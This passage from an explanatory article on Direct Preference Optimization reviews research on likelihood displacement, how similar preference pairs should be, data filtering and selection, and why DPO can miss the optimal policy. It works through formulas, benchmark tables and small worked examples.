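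The experiment may overstate how often this happens in practice. All the training data concerned unsafe requests, and the models had at most 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues also chose the largest learning rate at which the loss still fell. They don't claim displacement is usually catastrophic, and they point out that many developers have used DPO successfully.

### Filtering and the SFT term

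Razin and colleagues compared three remedies. The first was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, which is about 18 pairs. The second was to add an SFT term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\big]$$

The extra term rewards a higher probability for the chosen response, regardless of what happens to the rejected one. It also directly rewards the words before the point where the responses differ, which DPO does not. For a single pair, it adds λ‖*g_c*‖² to the rate at which the chosen response's log-probability changes. With β = 0.1, a gradient weight of one half, and an inner product 1.5 times as large as ‖*g_c*‖², any λ above 0.025 keeps the chosen response from becoming less probable. A full dataset may need a larger λ, because other pairs can also lower the response's probability.

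The third remedy was to use pairs whose responses differed more. The chosen response was a refusal from one of a varied set of models, and the rejected response was a harmful answer. Human raters had labelled these responses. All three remedies prevented the drop in refusals, and filtering raised the refusal rate more than the SFT term did. The next table shows how the average log-probability of the chosen responses changed.

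| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with the SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on the better-separated data | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |

Filtering worked even though the chosen responses still became much less probable. It probably worked because most of the lost probability went to other refusals instead of harmful answers. A fall in the chosen response's log-probability is therefore a poor measure of harm by itself. The SFT term prevented the fall but increased refusals less than filtering did, although Razin and colleagues had picked its weight, λ, from three values to give the highest refusal rate on the training prompts.

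The filter had to discard most of the pairs to work. Keeping up to 15% of them gave similar results, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate again. Most of the high-scoring pairs contained two responses of the same kind, so keeping only pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer might have worked about as well without CHES. Razin and colleagues don't report this comparison. They also leave open whether the filter helps in general instruction following, where responses don't fall neatly into two kinds.

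### Later work on single tokens

Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly build on the link between similarity and displacement instead of repeating the CHES tests. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a single training step on one pair made the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, while barely changing an unrelated response. Responses close in meaning also became more probable, which the paper suggests may cause displacement. If decreases spread in the same way, lowering the probability of a rejected response would also lower that of a chosen response close to it in meaning.

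*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses "noisy" for pairs whose responses are similar by the model's own measures, and links these pairs to displacement. This is a different problem from label noise. In the refusal experiment, the labels ranked refusals above harmful answers, and relabelling the pairs in which both responses were refusals made little difference.

Several newer methods treat shared and differing tokens separately. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that common tokens take up much of both responses but do little to distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one. Leaving them out of the preference score made the two responses' gradients less alike, as the token-by-token analysis predicts. The mask depends only on token frequency, so it would also remove a common word that was the decisive error.

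*TD-DPO* (2026), a study of dialogue for autism therapy, builds pairs to differ in a few key tokens. Its loss weights the shared and differing tokens separately because plain DPO can damage well-formed shared text. The next section covers factors other than displacement that affect whether such pairs make good training data.

*GAW-PO* (2026) weights each rejected token by how its gradient interacts with the chosen response, and so targets the inner product that causes the fall. It criticises an earlier method for ignoring context, since that method counts a rejected token as shared if it appears anywhere in the chosen response. The same word can have a different gradient in a different context, as the two uses of "today" show.

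### When displacement is harmless

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one. This happens most easily when a prompt has many good answers. A model almost never writes any particular 200-word reply, so making that reply less probable matters little if similar replies replace it. Lowering the chosen response's probability may even be desirable if both responses were bad, as they often are in the harmless half of Anthropic-HH.

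Displacement is more dangerous when good answers are few or when the most likely alternatives are harmful. In mathematics, for example, almost any shift away from a correct solution moves probability to a wrong one. In the noon meeting example, probability could move harmlessly to "today the meeting starts at noon" or harmfully to "the meeting starts at ten today". The loss is the same in both cases, so developers must sample new responses from the trained model to find out which has happened.

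## Whether small differences make good training data

Razin and colleagues' filter discards pairs whose responses have internal representations in the model that are too similar, but some researchers make similar pairs on purpose. They do this because the labels used in DPO record which response was preferred but not why. If the chosen response is both more accurate and more cheerful than the rejected one, the model may learn accuracy, cheerfulness or both. If the responses differ only in accuracy, there is little else for it to learn.

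### Revising the rejected response

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) built such pairs with a method called CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions). Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model they wanted to train, answers a prompt, and its answer becomes the rejected response. GPT-4-turbo then revises the answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging. It is instructed to copy every part that needs no correction, and its revision becomes the chosen response. From 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts, they kept about 29,000 pairs after dropping revisions that changed the length too much.

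Even a minimal revision can mix a correction with padding. In one pair, the prompt contains a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris. At one point, Llama's answer gives the number in Paris as two. The revision corrects this but also adds an unnecessary remark about Paris as a culinary capital.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues made three other datasets from the same prompts:

- In "on-policy judge", GPT-4-turbo picks the better of two answers by Llama.
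- "Off-policy judge" reuses UltraFeedback's existing pairs. Models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen responses.
- In "Stronger Preferred", GPT-4-turbo answers the prompt from scratch, and its answer is always chosen over Llama's.

They trained Llama on each dataset for 18 epochs and tested it after every epoch on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Before this training, Llama scored 41.45% on the June 2024 version and 40.5% on the August version. The table shows the gain in points at the best epoch, with the average over all epochs in brackets. Token overlap is the number of distinct tokens the two responses share, divided by the number that appear in either.

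| Dataset | Token overlap | Edit distance (characters) | DPO, June | DPO, August | Best gain with any loss, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 43% | 1,108 | +0.55 (−1.68) | +5.05 (+2.77) | +7.65 |
| On-policy judge | 39% | 1,258 | +4.00 (+0.56) | +5.20 (+2.71) | +4.65 |
| Off-policy judge | 18% | 1,203 | +1.10 (−0.74) | +4.30 (+2.85) | +2.70 |
| Stronger Preferred | 24% | 1,607 | −5.00 (−6.94) | −3.10 (−4.40) | +2.45 |

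The gain of 7.65 points closes 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo, but it didn't come from DPO. It came from APO-zero, a loss that the same paper introduces. With *r_c* and *r_r* as the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(r_c) + \sigma(r_r)$$

This loss always increases the chosen response's probability, whereas DPO only increases the difference between the two rewards. With plain DPO, CLAIR did worse than the on-policy pairs on the June questions and about as well on the August ones. These results therefore give a DPO user no reason to collect revisions instead of asking a judge to choose between two of the model's own answers.

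The figure of 7.65 also overstates the typical gain, because the researchers picked the epoch that scored best on the benchmark itself. The average gain over all epochs was 2.93 points. More than half of the improvement came from trivia questions, where the score rose from 34.3% to 49.2%, but the score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell from 43.7% to 39.0%.

The comparison with Stronger Preferred is better evidence for small edits. GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen responses in both datasets, revising Llama's answers for CLAIR and writing new ones for Stronger Preferred. CLAIR's best result with DPO was 5.6 points higher on the June questions and 8.2 points higher on the August ones. But when Llama learned to imitate only the chosen responses through SFT, the new answers raised the August score by up to 5.05 points, against 2.70 for the revisions. The harm therefore came from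 contrasting the answers written from scratch with Llama's, which probably differed in style as well as in quality. Another possible explanation is that CLAIR's chosen responses are closer to what Llama already writes, because a revision keeps much of its wording.

CLAIR's edits are also minimal only by comparison. Their edit distance of 1,108 characters amounts to roughly 200 words of changes, only 12% less than the distance between two answers that Llama wrote independently.

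### Quality gap per token of difference

Small edits are useful only if they improve the response. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, put both conditions into one number, the distance-calibrated reward margin:

$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here the reward margin, *r_Δ*, is a reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one (it is not the margin in the DPO loss). *e_Δ* is the edit distance between the two responses in tokens, and *p_Δ* is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. A high DCRM means a large gain in quality for a small change.

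In the noon meeting example, one word differs, so *e_Δ* = 1, and the reference model's log-probabilities were −8 and −7, so *p_Δ* = 1. If the reward model scores the correct answer 0.04 higher, a typical margin in this study, the numerator is σ(0.04) − 0.5 = 0.01 and the denominator is 3, giving a DCRM of about 0.0033. Two long answers with the same reward margin, an edit distance of 430 and a log-probability difference of 120 would have a DCRM of 0.000018, more than 180 times lower. A trivial synonym swap with a reward margin of only 0.0004 would get 0.000033 if both distances were again 1, which would still rank it above the long answers. The formula therefore favours near-identical pairs, including some from which a model could learn almost nothing.

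Huang and Goyal compared three ways of making a dataset from UltraFeedback prompts. In the first, one model writes five responses, and the reward model ArmoRM picks the best and the worst. In the second, two models write one response each, and ArmoRM picks the winner. The third uses the same two responses but always prefers the one from the model with the better reputation. The table gives the averages for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat after DPO. The last column is the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, which was 12.6% before training.

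| Source of the responses | Edit distance (tokens) | Log-prob. difference | Reward margin | DCRM (× 0.00001) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2's own | 427 | 32 | 0.028 | 4.5 | 22.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 370 | 92 | 0.017 | 2.9 | 15.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 526 | 159 | 0.021 | 1.6 | 15.5% |
| Gemma and Mistral, labelled by ArmoRM | 542 | 226 | 0.020 | 1.1 | 14.1% |
| Gemma always over Mistral | 542 | 226 | 0.010 | 0.4 | 13.3% |

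When the training data always preferred Gemma's responses, LLaMA-2 fell below its untrained scores on three of four measures: the raw AlpacaEval win rate, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. Gemma-2B, trained with Llama-3-8B's responses always preferred to Mistral's, fell below its starting point on only one of the four. For LLaMA-3.2-1B, three scores fell according to the main text, but only two according to the appendix.

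The last two rows contain the same responses, so similarity can't explain the difference between them. ArmoRM scored Gemma's response higher in about 70% of the pairs, so the fixed rule contradicted ArmoRM's scores in about 30%. Labels that always favour one model also reward that model's habits. LLaMA-2 began to use more emojis and bullet points, which were more common in Gemma's responses than in Mistral's.

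Across all their trained models, Huang and Goyal correlated each measure with the improvement in length-controlled win rate. The correlation was 0.59 for DCRM, 0.43 for the reward margin, −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for the log-probability difference. DCRM thus accounts for about a third of the variation in that improvement. Its correlation with improvement was 0.49 on Arena-Hard and 0.20 on MT-Bench.

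These correlations don't isolate the effect of similarity, because the pairs with the highest DCRM are also the ones the model wrote itself, and training on a model's own responses may help for other reasons. A higher DCRM also doesn't always come with a higher win rate. LLaMA-3.2-1B's own pairs had about twice the DCRM of pairs from the larger Llama-3-8B, but training on them gave it a win rate of only 22.8%, compared with 27.8% for the Llama-3-8B pairs.

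A better test keeps the responses fixed and changes only how they are paired. Huang and Goyal took existing pools of five responses per model and chose the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the one with the largest reward margin. They tested three pools for each of three models, and the length-controlled win rate rose in all nine comparisons, by 0.05 to 3.75 points. For a given pool, then, giving up a little reward margin for closer responses seems to help.

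Closeness alone was much less useful. When Huang and Goyal dropped the reward margin from the formula, so that it selected the closest pair, LLaMA-2's win rate was 14.8%, against 22.4% with the full formula. Dropping the edit distance instead raised the win rate to 24.0% but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 16.1% to 14.6%. Most of the benefit comes from the reward margin, and the evidence that edit distance helps is mixed.

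### The case for a wide quality gap

Other studies ignore the wording and recommend pairs in which one response is clearly better. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, start from the fact that most pairs have a single label. If a share *p* of people prefers the chosen response, an ideal loss would give weight *p* to that order and 1 − *p* to the opposite one. The usual loss gives all the weight to the recorded order. With Δ as the reward gap, the two losses for a pair differ by (1 − *p*)Δ. Lin and colleagues average the square of this error over the dataset and write it as

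$$\mathrm{MSE} = \Big[\mathrm{Var}(p) + \big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^2\Big]\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^2\big]$$

They conclude that preferences should be strong on average and similar from pair to pair, which would make the first factor small. But splitting the error into two factors assumes that *p* and Δ are unrelated, while under Bradley–Terry *p* is σ(Δ). If we account for this relationship, the squared error for a pair is zero when the responses are tied, peaks at a reward gap of about 1.3 and then declines. A tie does no harm by this measure because its loss is the same whichever response is labelled as preferred. The derivation therefore favours wide gaps over moderate ones but gives no reason to remove near ties.

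The experiments are more persuasive. Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic-HH and measured the absolute difference between its scores for the two responses in each pair, which they call the preference difference. They then asked GPT-4 to judge 512 pairs 12 times each. Among the 20% of pairs with the smallest differences, GPT-4's 12 judgements were unanimous for less than 40% of pairs, and it agreed with the dataset's label on fewer than half. Among the 20% with the largest differences, its judgements were unanimous for more than half of the pairs, and it agreed with 83% of the labels.

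For DPO, they computed the preference difference from the implicit rewards of a model they had already trained on the dataset. They ranked the pairs by this difference and trained Llama-2-7B on the top-ranked ones. GPT-4 then compared the resulting model's answers with the dataset's chosen responses.

| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (the SFT model) | 53.1% |
| All pairs | 66.8% |
| Best random subset (90% of pairs) | 62.2% |
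| Best filtered subset (60% of pairs) | 73.6% |

Lin and colleagues tried several cut-offs and reported the best, so the gain they report is somewhat inflated. In their RLHF experiments, results got worse when they removed too many pairs, and they suggest that the model learned too simple a preference from those that remained. Filtering probably helps partly by removing unreliable labels, since the labels GPT-4 rejected were concentrated among the pairs with small differences. If so, the gain from filtering is not evidence that correctly labelled pairs with small differences are harmful to train on.

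Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, tried to separate hard pairs from mislabelled ones. They split the data in half, trained a DPO model on each half and measured its loss on the other half. They did this three times and ranked pairs by their average loss. A low loss marks an "easy" pair, one where models not trained on it favour the response labelled better by a wide margin. The ranking was stable, in that 300 test pairs became easy in much the same order across 40 runs with four models.

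Selective DPO trains only on the easiest pairs. On UltraFeedback, keeping the easiest half raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of Mistral-7B from 15.1% to 27.1% and that of Llama-3-8B from 18.2% to 24.9%. The DPO baselines come from another team's paper, so training settings may explain some of the difference. But in the Selective DPO team's own runs with four models, including the difficult pairs also lowered the win rate, by 9.4%.

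Gao, Li and colleagues argue that the difficult pairs are too hard for the model, not mislabelled. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs didn't help, and larger models could use more of the difficult data. The best share of a dataset to train on was 64% for a Qwen-2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for one with 14 billion. But the flipping test rules out only that most of the hardest labels are wrong. If a third of them were wrong, flipping them all would leave two thirds wrong, and if the pairs were near ties, their labels would be arbitrary before and after flipping.

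Throwing out difficult pairs can also weaken the model's other skills. Mistral scored 30.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after ordinary DPO, but 14.5% after training on the easiest half of the pairs. Part of the drop came from correct answers in the wrong format, and keeping 60% of the pairs raised the score to 28.6%.

### How good the chosen response has to be

A quality gap doesn't measure absolute quality, because two poor answers can be as far apart as two good ones. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen response matters most. In their experiments, models consistently improved when the chosen responses were better and the rejected ones stayed the same, but changing the quality of the rejected responses made little difference. When they kept the gap constant, pairs with better chosen responses produced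 better models.

Their theory describes the policy that minimises the DPO loss when chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently from two distributions, π_c and π_r:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A response gains probability relative to others if it is chosen more often than it is rejected. In a made-up example with β = 1, a model can give only three answers, one good, one fair and one poor. Before training, it gives them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time.

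| Chosen responses (good / fair / poor) | Rejected responses | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 / 50 / 20 | 10 / 40 / 50 | 81 / 17 / 2 |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 10 / 40 / 50 | 94 / 6 / 0.5 |
| 30 / 50 / 20 | 5 / 25 / 70 | 85 / 14 / 1 |
| 30 / 50 / 20 | 30 / 50 / 20 | 60 / 30 / 10 |

Improving the chosen responses helps more here than making the rejected ones worse, as in Pan and colleagues' experiments. In the first row, the chosen responses are worse on average than what the model already writes, but training on them still improves it because the good answer is chosen three times as often as it is rejected. With β = 0.1, the same data would raise the model's probability of giving the good answer above 99.9%. Pan and colleagues play down this possibility, calling it unreasonable to expect a model much better than its chosen responses, but their formula allows it whenever the data contain some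 good answers and these are chosen more often than they are rejected.

Real training is harder, because the data may not include the model's own best answers. Pan and colleagues prove that, in their idealised setting, DPO gives no signal to raise the probability of a good response that appears in the data as neither chosen nor rejected. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues warn that raising the probability of mediocre chosen responses can make a strong model worse. On the off-policy pairs, where most chosen responses came from weaker models, their best loss was APO-down, which lowers the probability of both responses but lowers that of the rejected one more.

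Delta learning, used for Olmo 3, labels responses by the size of the model that wrote them. This is a fixed rule, like the one that always preferred Gemma to Mistral, but its two Qwen models differ far more in size than Gemma and Mistral do, so it should produce fewer wrong labels. The trained model still learns any other differences between the two sources, such as the readiness to abandon correct answers that Blank and colleagues measured. Stronger Preferred, one of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' four datasets, also used two sources of very different ability, and it gave the worst DPO results of the four.

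### Three kinds of similarity

The recommendations seem to conflict because "similar" can refer to wording, to quality or to the model's internal representations. The table lists each study's claims about these kinds of similarity.

| Study | Wording | Quality | Internal representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| D'Oosterlinck and colleagues | Keep close | Revise to improve | Not measured |
| Huang and Goyal | Keep close | Wide gap | Not measured |
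| Lin and colleagues | Not considered | Wide, consistent gap | Not measured |
| Gao, Li and colleagues | Not considered | Clear gap, as judged by the model | Not measured |
| Pan and colleagues | Not considered | Good chosen response | Not measured |
| Razin and colleagues | No clear effect | Not varied | Avoid high similarity |

There is little conflict between keeping two responses close in wording and making them differ widely in quality. A revision that fixes a serious error by changing a few words does both. The aims conflict only when keeping the wording close also shrinks the quality gap, and in Huang and Goyal's experiments that reduction was modest. When they used DCRM to choose pairs from LLaMA-3.2-1B's own responses, the average edit distance fell by 18% and the log-probability difference by 47%, while the reward margin fell by 15%.

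The warnings about likelihood displacement are harder to reconcile with this advice. They concern the probability of the chosen response, while the evidence for close wording comes mainly from benchmark scores. A model can score better even as the chosen responses become less probable, as in Razin and colleagues' experiment with filtered refusals.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked probabilities on 100 held-out pairs from each dataset. With DPO, the implicit rewards of both responses were relatively high early in training, then moved towards the low values that APO-down produces. This happened on all four datasets, so close wording wasn't the only cause. The fall in rewards may explain why CLAIR did best with APO-zero. If revised pairs are useful but DPO lets the chosen response become less likely, training on them with a loss that keeps its probability up should produce a larger gain.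 The August results weaken this explanation, because in them plain DPO's best gain on CLAIR was 5.05 points, close to APO-zero's 5.95.

Similar wording also doesn't guarantee a high CHES score, because the score depends partly on length. In the restaurant example, the revision is longer than the original, which should lower the score. Computing CHES for CLAIR's pairs would show whether they are at risk of displacement.

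These benchmark results are not much of a guide to pairs that differ in only a word or two. In Huang and Goyal's datasets, the average edit distance was never below 197 tokens. DCRM would rank the noon meeting pair far above a typical pair in those datasets, but a one-word difference early in a long shared text may also cause displacement. Anyone training on such pairs should therefore add an SFT term or use a loss like APO-zero, and check the chosen responses' probabilities as well as the benchmark scores.

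## Why DPO can miss the best policy

DPO can miss the best policy even with better-chosen pairs, unlimited data and correct labels, because its derivation depends on conditions that real training rarely meets.

### The suboptimality gap

The suboptimality gap is the expected true reward of the best policy minus that of the learned policy. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, subtract the KL penalty from both, so that the gap measures the objective that DPO and RLHF share. With *r\** as the true reward and π\* as the best policy, this gives

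$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r^*(x,y)\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad V(\pi^*)-V(\pi)=\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The second equation follows from the first section's formula for the reward in terms of π\*. The gap is zero only when the learned policy matches the best one.

In the two-response example with β = 1, the best policy raises the probability of B, the better response, from 40% to 64%. An untrained model has a gap of 0.12. A model that always gives B has the highest possible expected reward, but its gap is 0.44 because it has moved too far from the reference. By this measure, overfitting a correct preference can be worse than not training.

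With unlimited data, DPO finds the best policy if the Bradley–Terry model holds, the language model can express that policy, and the comparisons cover the responses that matter. The loss is then lowest when each pair's margin equals its true reward difference, and only the best policy produces those margins.

### When no single reward explains the labels

The Bradley–Terry model can fail when a dataset combines the views of many people. Suppose one third of annotators rank three responses A > B > C, another third rank them B > C > A, and the rest rank them C > A > B. Two thirds of all annotators then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that no Bradley–Terry reward can produce such a cycle.

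Fitting each pair on its own would give a margin of ln(2) ≈ 0.69, but the margins around a cycle must add up to zero. If the data contain equal numbers of all three comparisons, DPO's loss is lowest when every margin is zero, which leaves the model unchanged. If most comparisons are between A and B, DPO favours A over B. A reward model trained with Bradley–Terry has the same problem. This example also has no true reward to define the best policy, so the rest of this section assumes that one exists.

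### When the model can't express the best policy

A language model has billions of parameters, but there are far more possible prompts and responses, so it can't set every probability independently. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show what DPO does when the true reward lies outside the set 𝓡 of implicit rewards that the model can express. Statisticians call this misspecification. With unlimited labels, DPO finds

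$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*_{ij}\,\|\,p_{ij}(r)\big)$$

Here *p\*ᵢⱼ* is the true probability that people prefer response *i* to response *j*, *pᵢⱼ(r)* is the probability under the implicit reward *r*, and *nᵢⱼ* is how often the dataset compares the two. If the true reward is in 𝓡, every term can be zero regardless of the counts. Otherwise, DPO can't fit every pair exactly, and which pairs it fits well depends on the counts.

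In one example, three responses have rewards of 2 (best), 1 (middle) and 0 (worst), and the reference model produces each with probability 1/3. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and produces the best, middle and worst responses with probabilities proportional to *e*^(−θ), *e*^θ and 1. It ranks the middle response above the worst only if θ is positive, and the best above the middle only if θ is negative, so no value of θ ranks all three correctly.

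The table works the example out for β = 1, with unlimited labels that follow the true preferences exactly.

| Comparisons in the data | Best | Middle | Worst | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| Nearly all middle against worst | 9% | 67% | 24% | 0.85 |
| 80% middle against worst, 10% each of the others | 24% | 44% | 32% | 0.91 |
| Equal numbers of all three | 48% | 21% | 31% | 1.17 |
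| Nearly all best against middle | 51% | 19% | 31% | 1.20 |
| Best policy with one parameter | 66% | 9% | 25% | 1.42 |

When most comparisons are between the middle and worst responses, DPO learns that the middle one is better. But increasing θ to reflect this also makes the best response less likely. If the other two types of comparison are equally common, the model moves in the wrong direction once middle-against-worst comparisons make up more than about 65% of the data. This shift makes the best response less probable and a worse one more probable, whereas likelihood displacement lowers both probabilities.

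RLHF with the correct reward would reach the policy in the last row regardless of the comparison counts. It optimises the expected reward directly, and it can't lower that reward below its starting value, because leaving the model unchanged is always an option and incurs no penalty.

### Adding an offset to each response

The correction that Gopalan and colleagues propose, AuxDPO, gives each response *y* in the data its own trainable offset, δ(*x*, *y*). It adds the offsets to the margin in the DPO loss, subject to a constraint:

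$$m_{\mathrm{aux}}=m+\delta(x,y_c)-\delta(x,y_r),\qquad \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]=0$$

The offsets account for the part of the reward that the policy can't represent. The constraint limits them to changes in reward that wouldn't alter the first step of reinforcement learning from the reference model, so they can't account for the part that the policy should learn.

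In the three-response example, the constraint requires the best and middle responses to have the same offset. Setting that offset 1.5 above the worst response's, with θ = −0.5, matches all three rewards exactly. The comparison counts then don't affect the result, as long as the data link all three responses. AuxDPO's expected reward is 1.20, below the 1.42 that the policy could reach, because AuxDPO relies on an approximation that holds only near the reference model. The approximation is much better when the penalty is strong. With β = 10, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.050, and the best value is −0.053.

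Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions. In a second test, they trained on part of MMLU-Pro, pairing the correct answer with a wrong one. They compared AuxDPO with DPO, IPO and DPOP, a DPO variant designed to keep the chosen response's probability from falling.

| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
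|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

AuxDPO also did well in tests of how often a model scores the correct or chosen response above the alternative, although IPO beat it in one test with Llama-3.2-1B. AuxDPO's advantage over DPO was significant when training was limited to the last layer or a small set of added weights, which fits the theory. None of these comparisons includes RLHF, so they don't show whether AuxDPO reaches its intended policy.

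It is also unclear why AuxDPO helps when all the parameters are trainable. Llama-3.1-8B has far more parameters than UltraFeedback has responses, so the exact constraint will usually force every offset to zero, which makes AuxDPO equivalent to DPO. For large models, AuxDPO replaces the constraint with a penalty on each batch, so the gain probably comes from this looser version.

The three-response example has limited implications for language models, because a model with more parameters than the dataset has responses can usually fit almost any rewards on those responses, at least approximately. Misspecification then matters mainly for the many prompts and responses outside the data, where DPO has a different problem.

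### When the data leave responses out

A response that appears in no pair has no direct effect on the DPO loss. As long as the chosen and rejected responses in each pair keep the same relative probabilities, the loss is the same whether the missing response has a probability of 0.1% or 90%. During reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses, and the developers can compute the reward and the KL penalty on them.

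Theorists call this data requirement "coverage". Swamy and colleagues credit Song and colleagues (2024) with proving that DPO and IPO need stronger coverage than online RLHF, because without it they can't keep the policy close to the reference model. As Gopalan and colleagues state the condition, no policy the model can express may make any response more than *C* times as probable as the reference model does. A reference model that gives every response a probability of at least 1/*C* would guarantee this, but there could then be at most *C* responses, so for open-ended text *C* would have to be too large to be useful. Even full coverage isn't enough by itself, because DPO can still lower the expected reward in the three-response example, which meets the condition with *C* = 3.

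Poor coverage also explains why some optima of the DPO loss give the chosen responses almost no probability. Fisch and colleagues show this under the assumptions from the section on flipped labels, that pairs share no responses and the model can adjust each probability separately. The loss then approaches its minimum whenever the rejected responses' probabilities approach zero and the chosen responses' probabilities stay above zero, however small, so nearly all the probability can go to responses outside the dataset.

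Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and β = 0.1. One trained policy gives the chosen response with probability 0.9 and the rejected one with probability 9 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Another gives them with probabilities 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵⁰. In both cases, the chosen response is 10⁴⁴ times as probable as the rejected one, so the margin is about 10.1 and the loss about 0.00004. The second policy almost always writes some other response, and the loss on this pair doesn't constrain what that response is.

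This result shows which policies the loss allows, but not which one training will reach. To study training, Fisch and colleagues analyse a bag-of-words model, which chooses each word independently and ignores word order. Training this model with DPO on one pair raises the scores of words that are more common in the chosen response and lowers the scores of those more common in the rejected one.

For the two sentences about the noon meeting, training changes only the scores of "noon" and "nine", raising the first and lowering the second by the same amount, *s*. If the model knows only the seven words in the two sentences and starts with equal scores for all of them, training has the following effect.

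| *s* | Log-ratio of chosen to rejected | Probability of the chosen sentence | Probability of "noon" six times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 118,000 | 1 in 118,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 103,000 | 0.14% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 in 522,000 | 4.2% |
| 4 | 8 | 1 in 822 million | 59% |

The DPO loss falls in every row, but the model ends up repeating "noon". The chosen sentence becomes slightly more probable at first. This is consistent with the theorem, which proves only that an upper limit on the sentence's probability falls throughout training. The bag-of-words model is an extreme case, because a real language model takes earlier words into account and can learn to write "noon" only where it belongs.

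Fisch and colleagues conclude from the same model that the chosen response's probability falls faster when the two responses are similar. Early stopping is then a compromise, because the policy may not have learned enough from dissimilar pairs by the time similar pairs become harmful.

### Reward model distillation

Fisch and colleagues propose training a reward model first and then making the policy's margins match its scores. They call this reward model distillation. For two responses *y*₁ and *y*₂, the loss is

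$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-m(y_1,y_2)\big)^2\Big]$$

where *r* is the reward model's score and *m* is the margin of *y*₁ over *y*₂. Training needs no reinforcement learning, and the developers can compute all the scores in advance. The pairs don't need labels, so they can add as many new pairs as they like. If the pairs cover every possible response and the reward model is correct, the loss is lowest at the best policy. This holds even if people's choices don't follow Bradley–Terry.

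The reward model's scores are finite, so the margins that the policy has to match are finite too. IPO also has a finite target, but it uses the same one for every pair, so its targets can conflict. Suppose A beats B and B beats C. With IPO's target of 0.5 for each pair, A ends up 1.0 ahead of C. Adding a third pair in which A beats C reduces that lead to 0.67, although the new label agrees with the others. In distillation, all the targets come from the same set of scores, so the target for A over C equals the sum of the targets for A over B and B over C.

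However, finite margins don't determine the probability of the chosen response. If the pairs share no responses, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses in a pair can both fall by the same factor without changing the distillation loss. Fisch and colleagues also test a "pessimistic" version that adds a penalty, *D*_KL(π_ref‖π), for giving too little probability to responses that the reference model often writes. This discourages the policy from moving nearly all its probability to unusual responses.

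The experiments tested these methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using a small PaLM 2 model. The same reward model relabelled all the pairs and later scored the results, so every training label agreed with the model used for evaluation. Each training set contained 30,000 of these pairs, and the share in which the longer summary won ranged from 20% to 80% across sets.

When the longer summary was preferred in half of the pairs or fewer, every distillation method beat both DPO and IPO. The best results there generally came from pessimistic distillation with five reward models, each trained on data with a different preference for length. When the longer summary was preferred in more than 60% of pairs, plain distillation did best. Adding the pessimistic penalty to ordinary DPO gave no benefit over distillation.

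The researchers knew that length was the source of the bias and built the set of five reward models around it, an advantage that a real project might lack. A set made from different checkpoints of one reward model brought no improvement.

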